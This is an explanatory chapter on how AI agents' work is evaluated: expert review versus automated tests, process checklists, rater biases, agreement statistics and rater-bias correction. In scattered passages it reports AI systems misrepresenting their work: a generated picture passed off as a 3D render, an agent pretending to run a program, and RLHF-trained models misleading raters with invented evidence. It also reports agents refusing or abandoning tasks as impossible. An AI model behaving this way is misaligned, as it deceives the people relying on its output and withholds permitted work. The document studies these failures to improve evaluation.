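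Evaluating such work takes professional skill. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. Only an evaluator who opened the 3D file could discover this. In another project, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but closer inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude. A client who looked only at the pictures might have accepted both designs.

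The difficulty of a project for an agent has little to do with how long it takes a person. Agents' success rate on the index stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but the models that the Center for AI Safety tested could not yet transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

The choice of tasks also explains why the best results in the autumn of 2025 were 47% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the index. Both compared AI work with a professional's and counted a tie as a success. But the index relies heavily on drawing, video and 3D modelling, and its projects are larger. The percentage of cases in which AI matches professionals therefore means little without a description of the cases.

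An organisation can also test models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, gave six models tasks from its own operations. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on its index of general capabilities. An employer knows what it needs better than an outside evaluator does, but its standard may not apply elsewhere.

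### What reviewers find in code that passes its tests

Software development is a good field for comparing automatic checks with expert judgement because it routinely uses both. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits a patch, a set of edits to the code. Automated tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge the patch into the official version.

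In METR's *Research Update* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's patches passed all the human-written tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 patches by hand, four of which had passed, and concluded that none could be merged as it stood. The table shows how many had each type of fault:

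| Fault | Failed the tests (11 patches) | Passed the tests (4 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a fairly good sign that the main function worked, but the other faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. One task asked for a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The reference tests ran it on ten kinds of input, including family emojis and negative positions. Such tests can't detect missing documentation or code that the next programmer will struggle to understand.

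METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get a passing patch ready to merge. This estimate is rough, and the percentages in the last column are also rough because only four patches passed. The reviewers were METR staff, who might apply different standards from the maintainers.

METR addressed this in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software faults. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason and estimated how close the patch was to being ready.

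The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for inconsistency in the reviews. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were still 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automated tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

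The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI patches at the same rate as human ones. It is also based on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have made the models' adjusted scores too low. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

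The human programmers had also usually been able to revise their work after comments from reviewers, while the models had a single attempt. METR therefore does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions might have fixed many of the problems.

Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions. In other cases, they found that a patch had passed the tests but broke another part of the program or did not solve the original problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality, an improvement that the acceptance rate alone would not show.

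Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. Such wrong rejections seem to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 software faults, and found that it had happened for only one fault.

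The company Cognition has since built maintainers' standards into a benchmark. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects helped set its criteria for merging code. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met these criteria on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. These tasks are much harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the low score does not mean that code quality has declined.

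### Judging the result or the process

So far, the reviewers have mostly judged finished work, but an evaluator can also read the trajectory and judge how the agent produced that work. The two judgements can differ because an agent may guess correctly, or may work carefully and make one mistake at the end. In METR's first study, the agent sometimes found the human programmer's solution online. METR excluded those runs because the agent's patch might have passed every test without showing that the agent could write one itself.

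Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, propose giving each task a compliance checklist, a list of yes-or-no questions about whether the agent followed a recommended procedure. The score is

$$\text{compliance} = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the answer to question $i$ is yes and 0 if it is no, and the weight $w_i$ is larger for steps that are riskier to skip. They wrote 133 such questions for 20 research tasks and tried them on agents running three OpenAI models. A language model answered the questions from the full trajectories.

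One task began with a Formula 1 race in which the driver Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. The agent had to find the next race and add up the points of all drivers over 28 in that race. The twelve questions covered steps such as looking up the season's calendar, naming the right race and using a program to calculate the total.

| Model | Compliance (out of 100) | Final answer | What went wrong |
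|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | Right | Added up the points without a program |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | Wrong | Made a mistake in identifying the drivers |
| o3-mini | 25 | Wrong | Skipped the calendar, named a race from the next season and pretended to run a program |

Gritta and colleagues conclude that compliance and accuracy measure different qualities. The two wrong answers support this because one came from a nearly complete search and the other was largely invented. A user who saw only the answers would have no reason to trust one agent more than the other.

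But the scores also depend heavily on the weights. GPT-4.1 lost 16 points on the only question it failed, because it did the arithmetic correctly but without a program. GPT-4.1-mini lost at most 3 points for choosing the wrong drivers, which made its answer wrong. That weighting may suit an organisation that needs to be able to check every calculation, but it is strange for someone who just wants the right total. Some questions also test whether the agent found the right race or drivers, so the scores reflect intermediate results as well as procedure.

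A fixed procedure is hard to reconcile with open-ended tasks. Gritta and colleagues want the questions to be precise but still allow different routes to the answer, which they call "a tricky balancing act". A checklist for the Minecraft house could reasonably require the agent to leave the villagers' houses standing, but if it required the walls to be built before the roof, it would reject good houses built in a different order.

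Reading trajectories can also show whether a test measured what it was supposed to. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran nine models ten times each on 71 cybersecurity tasks, which produced 6,390 trajectories. In each task, the agent had to break into a practice system and find hidden text. The institute's usual statistic is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts.

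The researchers began by reading some of the failed attempts at ten tasks, then used software to search for the patterns they had noticed. One model, which they call B4, refused the task in about 30% of its attempts. It typically entered its refusal in the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A table of results would have counted the refusals as failures, although they give no evidence about the model's ability.

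B4 seems to have refused some tasks almost every time. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, it hardly used the basic tools for running programs. The institute therefore could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it refused. Random refusals would hardly have affected the statistic, because every task would still have had several real attempts.

Other models gave up less openly. After a while they stopped using their tools and wrote long messages saying the task was impossible, or told the user what to do instead. The researchers caution that they did not follow a strict protocol when reading, and that their software examined messages one at a time. They can show that these problems were common, but they may have missed others.

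Trajectories can also reveal good work. The agent that published the breathing-exercise app spent about $25 building and submitting it, and about $975 checking whether Apple had replied. Kapoor and colleagues found in the logs that it had begun, unprompted, to hand these checks to smaller helper agents and to keep shorter notes. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. An evaluator couldn't have learned this from the app or the total bill, and the bill alone would have made the agent look wasteful.

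The logs also helped Kapoor and colleagues decide how much of the work to credit to the agent. They attribute four of the five human interventions during the project to Apple's rules or to a crash in the surrounding software, and one to the agent, which could not find its login details. They describe the decision not to count the crash against the agent as a judgement call. Someone deciding whether to buy the whole system might well have counted it.

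## How raters err and how disagreement is measured

Reasonable people can disagree about whether a software crash should count against an agent. Raters also disagree for worse reasons, for example because one is stricter or missed a collision. Averaging many ratings mostly cancels out random slips, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share.

### Common biases

Raters differ in severity partly because they have different thresholds for what counts as good. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches on nine aspects, such as audio quality and the delay before the agent replied. Two reviewers scored different recordings from the same nine batches, and one scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance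 of a score from the average.) This gap reflects a difference in severity only if neither reviewer systematically got worse recordings.

The stricter reviewer joined in May 2026, while the agent was improving, and the raw average hardly moved between March and August. After adjusting for the reviewers' severity, Zhang and Esposito found that the average rose by 0.53 standard deviations. The gap between the reviewers also depended on the question. It was 1.40 standard deviations for delays, where a reviewer must judge how long a pause is too long, but close to zero for whether the video froze. The reviewer who was stricter overall flagged critical failures less often.

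Halo is the tendency to let a general impression affect the scores for separate qualities. A nurse who likes a robot's smooth driving may also give it a higher score for safety. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers' ratings of their men's physique correlated 0.31 with their ratings of intelligence and 0.39 with their ratings of leadership. Such correlations don't prove halo, because the qualities themselves may be correlated. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, estimates of halo changed with the scoring form. An organiser can test for halo by having different people score safety and smoothness. If the correlation between the two scores then drops, halo probably caused some of the original correlation.

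Some raters avoid the ends of a scale, since a middling score is easier to defend and leaves room for better or worse runs later. In 1910 the psychologist Harry Hollingworth described a similar tendency in simple judgements of size, where people overestimated the small items in a series and underestimated the large ones. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that language models also tend to avoid extreme ratings. If three runs deserve a 1, a 3 and a 5 and a rater gives them a 2, a 3 and a 4, the order is right but the gaps are half the correct size. This rater has less influence on the average than someone who uses the whole scale.

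The order of options can affect people's choices even when the options are identical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave its position as a reason. When people score performances one after another, they can also judge each one against the one before, so that a mediocre run looks good after a terrible one. Devlin and colleagues suspected an effect of this kind in their navigation study.

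Raters may also judge the same work differently if they know who produced it, because they look for the quality they expect. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested this at a computer science conference in 2017. Only two of the four reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for famous authors and by 2.10 for authors from top companies.

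Raters tend to reward features that are easy to notice. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) collects evidence that people who compare chatbot answers overvalue length, formatting such as lists, and an assertive tone. People may also mark down an assistant for disagreeing with them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested one AI model with four different sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model was right 81.9% of the time if told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% if told to agree with the user.

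Almost 400 people then used one of the four versions to either discuss a policy question, such as the four-day week, or get comments on an email. They rated the accurate version as significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the others, so a company that used satisfaction to measure accuracy would have ranked its most accurate assistant last. The ratings were not necessarily wrong, because people were asked about their experience and the policy topics had no correct answer. The final emails were also about equally good whichever version people had used.

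### Limited knowledge, fatigue and persuasive mistakes

Findeis suggests that raters are especially prone to these biases when the work is hard to check. This is a serious problem when developers train a model on human approval, because the model can improve its ratings by making its mistakes harder to notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for such training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but on questions it got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.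 The trained model often supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. In a pilot study, they typically tried 2.4 simple tests per program, while the official check used 34 on average. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing just the two simplest tests. The students misjudged 31.3% of the model's programs before this training and 45.7% after it.

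Raters earned more for correct verdicts, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. But the models were small even for 2024, and the reward in the programming task closely copied the raters' shortcut. The experiments show convincingly that approval can rise without the work improving, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens with larger models or with raters who have a whole day to judge the work.

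Raters' explanations may not expose such mistakes. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain each choice. In a fifth of the trials, the page asking for the explanation showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible account of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. Some participants may have noticed without objecting, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, but a fluent explanation is still weak evidence that the rater judged carefully.

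Fatigue is harder to measure because late cases may differ from early ones. A 2011 study found that Israeli judges granted parole in about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and that the rate recovered after a meal break. Critics pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last. If an organiser gives each rater a different random order, late performances are on average no worse than early ones, so a steady fall in scores suggests that the raters have changed.

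### Measures of agreement

Suppose two nurses watch the same 100 trajectories and decide whether each is acceptable:

| | Second nurse accepts | Second nurse rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First nurse accepts | 80 | 10 |
| First nurse rejects | 5 | 5 |

Percentage agreement is the share of trajectories that get the same verdict from both, here 85%. But the first nurse accepts 90% of the trajectories and the second 85%. If they handed out verdicts at random at those rates, both would accept 76.5% of the time and both would reject 1.5% of the time, so they would agree on 78%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover:

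$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.78}{1 - 0.78} = 0.32$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa is low here because acceptance is so common. If both nurses had accepted 45 trajectories, rejected 40 and disagreed on the rest as before, they would still agree on 85%, but kappa would be 0.70. Some statisticians consider this dependence on the acceptance rate a flaw. Kilem Gwet's alternative, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.81 for the original table. The table itself is more useful than either figure, because it shows that when one nurse accepted a trajectory, the other agreed 91% of the time, but when one rejected it, the other agreed only 40% of the time. The low kappa is therefore a reason for concern if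 the hospital wants to catch unacceptable behaviour.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, is based on disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same performance, and $D_e$ is what it would be if someone shuffled all the ratings among the performances. The organiser decides how much each kind of disagreement counts, so a 1 against a 5 can count more than a 4 against a 5. For the two nurses, alpha is also 0.32.

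The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between performances. It has several versions, including one for consistency and one for absolute agreement. If one nurse scores four runs 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the consistency version is 1, because both nurses rank the runs identically and with the same gaps. The absolute agreement version is 0.77, because the second nurse always scores a point lower. Consistency is enough for ranking robots when the same nurses score all of them, but a pass mark requires absolute agreement.

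| Statistic | Suitable data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Verdicts in categories | Ignores agreement by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, with the same two raters throughout | Depends on how common each category is |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or scores, with any number of raters and with gaps in the data | Shares kappa's weakness, and depends on how disagreement is weighted |
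| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Low when the performances are all similar, even if raters differ little |

How much raters agree varies widely with what they are asked to judge. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) took 20 collections of human judgements about language and compared individual raters with the combined verdict of all raters, using kappa for categories and rank correlation for graded scores. Kappa was 0.74 for whether a summary was true to its source, but only 0.27 and 0.32 in two collections about whether a chatbot conversation was safe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.36 for identifying statements that were technically true but misleading, the lowest of any category in that study.

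Agreement percentages are hard to compare without allowing for chance. According to Findeis, people who compared pairs of chatbot answers for AlpacaEval, a widely used test, agreed with each other 65.7% of the time. If they chose the first and second answers equally often, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa about 0.31. By that measure, they agreed about as well as the two nurses, who agreed 85% of the time.

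### Adding raters or adding tasks

Averaging several ratings makes a score more reliable. If one rating has a reliability of $\rho$, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of $k$ comparable ratings:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Dankbaar and colleagues reported that agreement on the overall scale of the emergency-medicine exam was 0.50 for single raters and should reach 0.80 with four. But the 0.80 measures only how well other raters would reproduce the score on the same case. A trainee who treats a bleeding patient well may still do badly with a heart attack, and adding raters to the first case won't reveal that.

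Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a book in 1972, separates these sources of error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard equation, which breaks each score down into an overall mean and a contribution from every source:

$$X_{ptr} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_t + \nu_r + \nu_{pt} + \nu_{pr} + \nu_{tr} + \nu_{ptr,e}$$

The subscripts $p$, $t$ and $r$ stand for performer, task and rater. The term $\nu_r$ is a rater's general leniency or severity. Terms with two subscripts are interactions, so $\nu_{pt}$ is high when a performer is unusually good at a particular task, and $\nu_{pr}$ is high when a rater particularly likes a performer. The last term combines the three-way interaction with unexplained error.

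An organiser estimates the size of each contribution by having several raters score every performer on several tasks. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) works through a Californian science test in which pupils did five practical tasks, such as classifying leaves or testing lake water. Three raters scored each pupil's written answers from 0 to 4.

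| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil | 0.298 | 29% |
| Task | 0.092 | 9% |
| Rater | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Pupil × task | 0.493 | 48% |
| Pupil × rater | 0.000 | 0% |
| Task × rater | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| All three, and unexplained | 0.148 | 14% |

Nearly half the variation came from pupils doing well on some tasks and badly on others, and almost none from the raters. The generalisability coefficient shows how reliably a test with $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ raters would rank the pupils:

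$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{pt}^2}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma_{pr}^2}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma_{ptr,e}^2}{n_t n_r}}$$

The reliability coefficient is 0.73 with five tasks and three raters. With ten tasks and one rater it is 0.82, although each pupil gets only ten scores instead of 15. With a single task, even an unlimited number of raters could not raise it above 0.38. Yet two raters' scores on the same task would have correlated at about 0.84, and an organiser who checked only this figure would have thought the test excellent. The formula leaves out overall differences in task difficulty and rater severity because they affect all pupils equally. These differences do matter when there is a pass mark, and including them lowers the coefficient for five tasks and three raters from 0.73 to 0.70.

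The same pattern appears outside schools. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, compared three school tests with tests of Navy machinists in an engine room and Marine riflemen doing jobs such as installing a field telephone. The interaction between person and task accounted for 48% to 82% of the variation, and raters for a negligible share. Reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would have taken 8 to 35 tasks. *A generalizability study of the medical judgment vignettes interview* examined medical school admission interviews and found that the interaction between student and question accounted for 51% of the variation and the judges for 0.16%.

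Some of this apparent task effect may come from people performing differently from day to day. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* explains that most of these people did each task only once, so the analysis could not separate the effect of the task from the effect of the day. But Shavelson and colleagues tested 26 pupils twice on two tasks. Stable differences in who was good at which task made up 32% of the variation, and differences that changed between the two occasions made up 59%. A robot's evaluators should therefore have it repeat tasks as well as perform different ones.

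Scores depend more on who gives them when raters lack training or a clear standard. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, untrained online workers scored answers to creativity tests. Differences between raters accounted for 26.6% of the variation in scores when the task was to think of unusual uses for an object, and 56.9% when it was to imagine the consequences of an event.

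The hospital could run a small pilot to find out which situation it is in. Suppose the nurses have different favourites among the robots, with variances of 0.30 for robots, 0.10 for robot × task, 0.40 for robot × nurse and 0.20 for the rest. If each robot gets ten scores, the best way to divide them is the opposite of the best way for the science test:

| Division of ten scores | Science test | Hospital robots |
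|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 1 rater | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 5 tasks, 2 raters | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 2 tasks, 5 raters | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Researchers who evaluate AI models face the same choice, and their findings seem to conflict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gives more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) favours spreading ratings across items in all 15 budgets tested, significantly so in 14. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting as many as 100 ratings for each of a few items can be better.

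The purpose of the evaluation explains much of this conflict. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated tests in which one model matched human judgements better than another. One dataset contained chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. There, a test that compared the whole spread of opinion could detect the difference with 1,000 ratings, using 100 raters for each conversation. A test based only on the most common verdict needed 5,000 ratings. But on a set of social media comments, a single rating per comment was often most efficient.

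Pandita and colleagues also found that results look too certain if the analysis ignores that the same people rated many items. In one comparison, the p-value, which is lower for stronger evidence, was 0.019 when they treated the ratings of each conversation as coming from separate people and 0.045 when they accounted for who gave each rating.

### When disagreement is not an error

Two nurses may score the same robot run a 2 and a 4 for several reasons, not all of them mistakes. If one missed the moment when the robot clipped a crutch, a replay should change that nurse's score. If one thought the robot was a crash cart and the other thought it was a mail robot, their scores should move closer once both know its purpose. They may still disagree because one cares more about speed and the other about distance. Neither is wrong in that case, and training them until they agree would only hide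 the difference.

Having raters score some runs twice helps distinguish a settled view from a slip. If a nurse gives the same video a 2 on Monday and a 4 on Thursday, the difference is unlikely to reflect a principle. Findeis notes that raters often contradict themselves like this and that researchers rarely measure it. But consistency alone doesn't show that a rating reflects the rater's values, because a rater who always prefers the video on the right is also consistent.

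Evaluators disagree about what to do with the differences that remain. AI researchers commonly collect three to five ratings per item and merge them before releasing the data. Merging produces a single verdict, which a hospital needs when choosing between two robots, and averaging removes much of the random error. With only three ratings, the dissenting rating in a two-to-one split may be a minority view or a careless click.

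Supporters of perspectivism object that merging ratings treats all disagreement as noise. They are particularly concerned about judgements of toxic or offensive language, where the raters in the minority may be the people the language targets. An average can also match nobody's opinion, as with the test pilots who rated the same aircraft 4 or 7. If ten nurses give a robot a mean of 3 out of 5, all ten may find it middling, or five may love it and five may want it removed.

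Preserving differences between raters also has problems. Describing the spread of opinion takes many ratings per item, and *Who and What?* (2026), which supports perspectivism, concedes that poorer research groups may not be able to afford them. Separate ratings also preserve bias, so a severe rater can look like someone with a distinctive point of view. Wu's swaps suggest that some preferences are too weakly held to count as a point of view.

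The argument about cost concerns how many ratings to collect, not whether to keep them separate. The case for keeping them separate is stronger, because storing each rating with an anonymous rater code costs almost nothing, and individual ratings can't be recovered from an average. Anyone who needs an average can still calculate it. The hospital should still settle questions of fact, such as whether the robot touched a patient, by checking the recording rather than counting opinions. For questions of value, it should look at who disagrees. If the five nurses who want the robot off the ward are the ones who look after patients on crutches, the mean of 3 would hide the most useful result of the exercise.

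## Statistical correction of rater bias

Storing a rater code with each rating also makes it possible to correct the ratings afterwards. If one nurse scores the same runs lower than everyone else, software can estimate how severe that nurse is and adjust the scores. Zhang and Esposito did this for their AI job interviewer, and the adjustment revealed an improvement that a stricter reviewer's scores had hidden.

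### The many-facet Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch modelled the chance of a correct test answer as depending only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. In 1989 John Michael Linacre extended this to tests that need raters. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the formula:

$$\ln \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \lambda - \tau_k$$

$P(k)$ is the chance that a performer gets score $k$ from a particular rater on a particular task, so the left-hand side is the log-odds of scoring $k$ rather than $k-1$. The right-hand side contains the performer's ability $\theta$, the task's difficulty $\delta$, the rater's severity $\lambda$ and the step threshold $\tau_k$, which is high if raters are reluctant to go from $k-1$ to $k$.

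Suppose two agents attempt tasks that raters mark pass or fail, with task difficulty and threshold both set to 0. Agent A passes 73% of the time with a lenient rater of severity −1, and agent B passes 50% of the time with a harsh rater of severity +1. An agent's ability is then its log-odds of passing plus its rater's severity. A's log-odds are 1, so its ability is 1 + (−1) = 0. B's log-odds are 0, so its ability is 0 + 1 = 1. With a rater of severity 0, A would pass 50% of the time and B 73%, the reverse of the raw order.

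The same logic works for longer scales. On a scale from 0 to 2 with thresholds of −1 and 1, a performer of ability 0 gets an average score of 1 from a rater of severity 0, but only 0.6 from a rater of severity 1. Organisers often convert abilities back into a "fair average", the score expected from a rater of average severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses fair averages from 12 selected raters as the reference scores for language learners' essays.

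The severities were known in the example above, but normally the software has to estimate them from the ratings. The results for A and B are not enough, because two equally strict raters and abilities of 1 and 0 would produce the same pass rates. The raters therefore need to score some of the same performances. If both also score the same 100 runs by a third agent, and the lenient rater passes 73 while the harsh one passes 27, their severities differ by about 2. Two raters can also be compared indirectly if each has scored some of the same runs as a third rater.

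If every rater scores every performance, differences in severity cancel out of the comparison. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative teamwork, each of four raters scored all 148 submissions. The strictest gave a mean of 3.05 and the most lenient 5.36, but correcting for severity left the team scores unchanged. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero because it treats such differences as disagreement, although the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. A hospital with 30 short videos and five nurses could have each nurse score every video.

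### What the correction changes

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed 6,312 ratings of news summaries. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models, for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The researchers gave each rater separate thresholds for moving from one score to the next. These can reveal a rater who avoids the ends of the scale, scoring even weak summaries above the minimum but seldom giving the maximum.

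On raw averages, the model T5 ranked first among the AI models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above it and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked good only because lenient raters scored them. But most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a severe rater would have lowered the scores of every source. The researchers also fitted the Rasch model to each source separately because they could not get a joint version to work. Separate fits may not produce comparable scales. The analysis, which they call a proof of concept, shows that a correction can change a ranking considerably, but not that the new ranking is better.

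The basic formula gives each rater one severity for all occasions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that raters may change as they work, treat some performers differently, or react to the previous performance. Severity can also depend on the question. Zhang and Esposito's two reviewers differed greatly about delays and hardly at all about frozen video, so a single correction would be too small for delays and too large for frozen video.

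An extra term for each combination of rater and question can correct for bias that varies by question. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) added this term for nine AI models that answered ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. The term differed significantly from zero in 30 of the 90 combinations. Reversing the order of the questions also changed how readily some models gave higher ratings. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next higher rating fell by almost half.

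The fitted thresholds can also show that a scale is not working. They should rise from step to step, so that "strongly agree" requires more of the quality being measured than "agree" does. The thresholds for the question about violence did not rise this way, even though the nine models' ratings agreed well (alpha was 0.76). *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes other checks, such as how far the predicted ratings are from the actual ones and whether raters use every level of the scale.

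### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for analysing categorical ratings, such as acceptable or unacceptable, when nobody knows the right answers. It estimates a separate error pattern for each rater, because raters who accept too much make different mistakes from those who reject too much.

Suppose three nurses judge 1,000 runs, of which 800 are in fact acceptable. The first two nurses are lenient and the third is careful:

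| | Share of acceptable runs accepted | Share of unacceptable runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First nurse | 95% | 60% |
| Second nurse | 95% | 60% |
| Third nurse | 98% | 10% |

The software sees only the verdicts. In about 79 runs, the first two nurses accept and the third rejects. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote. The 79 disputed runs count as acceptable.
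2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each nurse's error pattern. The third nurse now seems to reject 9% of acceptable runs, and the other two seem to accept only 36% of unacceptable ones.
3. Use these patterns to revise the labels. Each disputed run now has a 17% chance of being unacceptable.
4. Recalculate the error patterns from the revised labels, and repeat until the figures stop changing. The disputed runs end up with an 82% chance of being unacceptable.

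Step 3 multiplies the overall share of each label by the chance that each nurse would give the observed verdict if that label were true:

$$P(k \mid \text{verdicts}) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_{m}(v_m \mid k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of runs with label $k$, and $\theta_m(v_m \mid k)$ is the chance that nurse $m$ gives verdict $v_m$ to such a run. With the final figures, the product is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.065 for "unacceptable" and 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.014 for "acceptable", so the probability of "unacceptable" is 0.065 / (0.065 + 0.014) = 82%.

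The algorithm can identify the third nurse as more reliable from how often the nurses agree. When one lenient nurse rejects a run, the third nurse also rejects it 61% of the time, but the other lenient nurse does so only 28% of the time. Majority voting gets about 85 of the 1,000 runs wrong, and the algorithm gets about 35 wrong. The third nurse alone would have got 36 wrong, so most of the gain comes from identifying the most reliable rater.

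*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method over majority voting when raters have different error patterns. The method needs some prior assumption about the raters, because the verdicts would fit equally well if the two labels were swapped and every nurse were usually wrong. It also ignores that some runs are harder to judge than others. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds terms for this, including one for how easily raters can guess the answer.

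A more serious assumption is that raters make their mistakes independently, given the true label. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) relies on it to combine two language models' labels for code comments. Language models learn from similar text and may well make the same mistakes. Labels from two raters are also not enough to determine both raters' error patterns, so the result depends heavily on other information. The study started the algorithm from 400 human labels and assumed that each model was more likely to be right than wrong.

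### Adjusting for style and length

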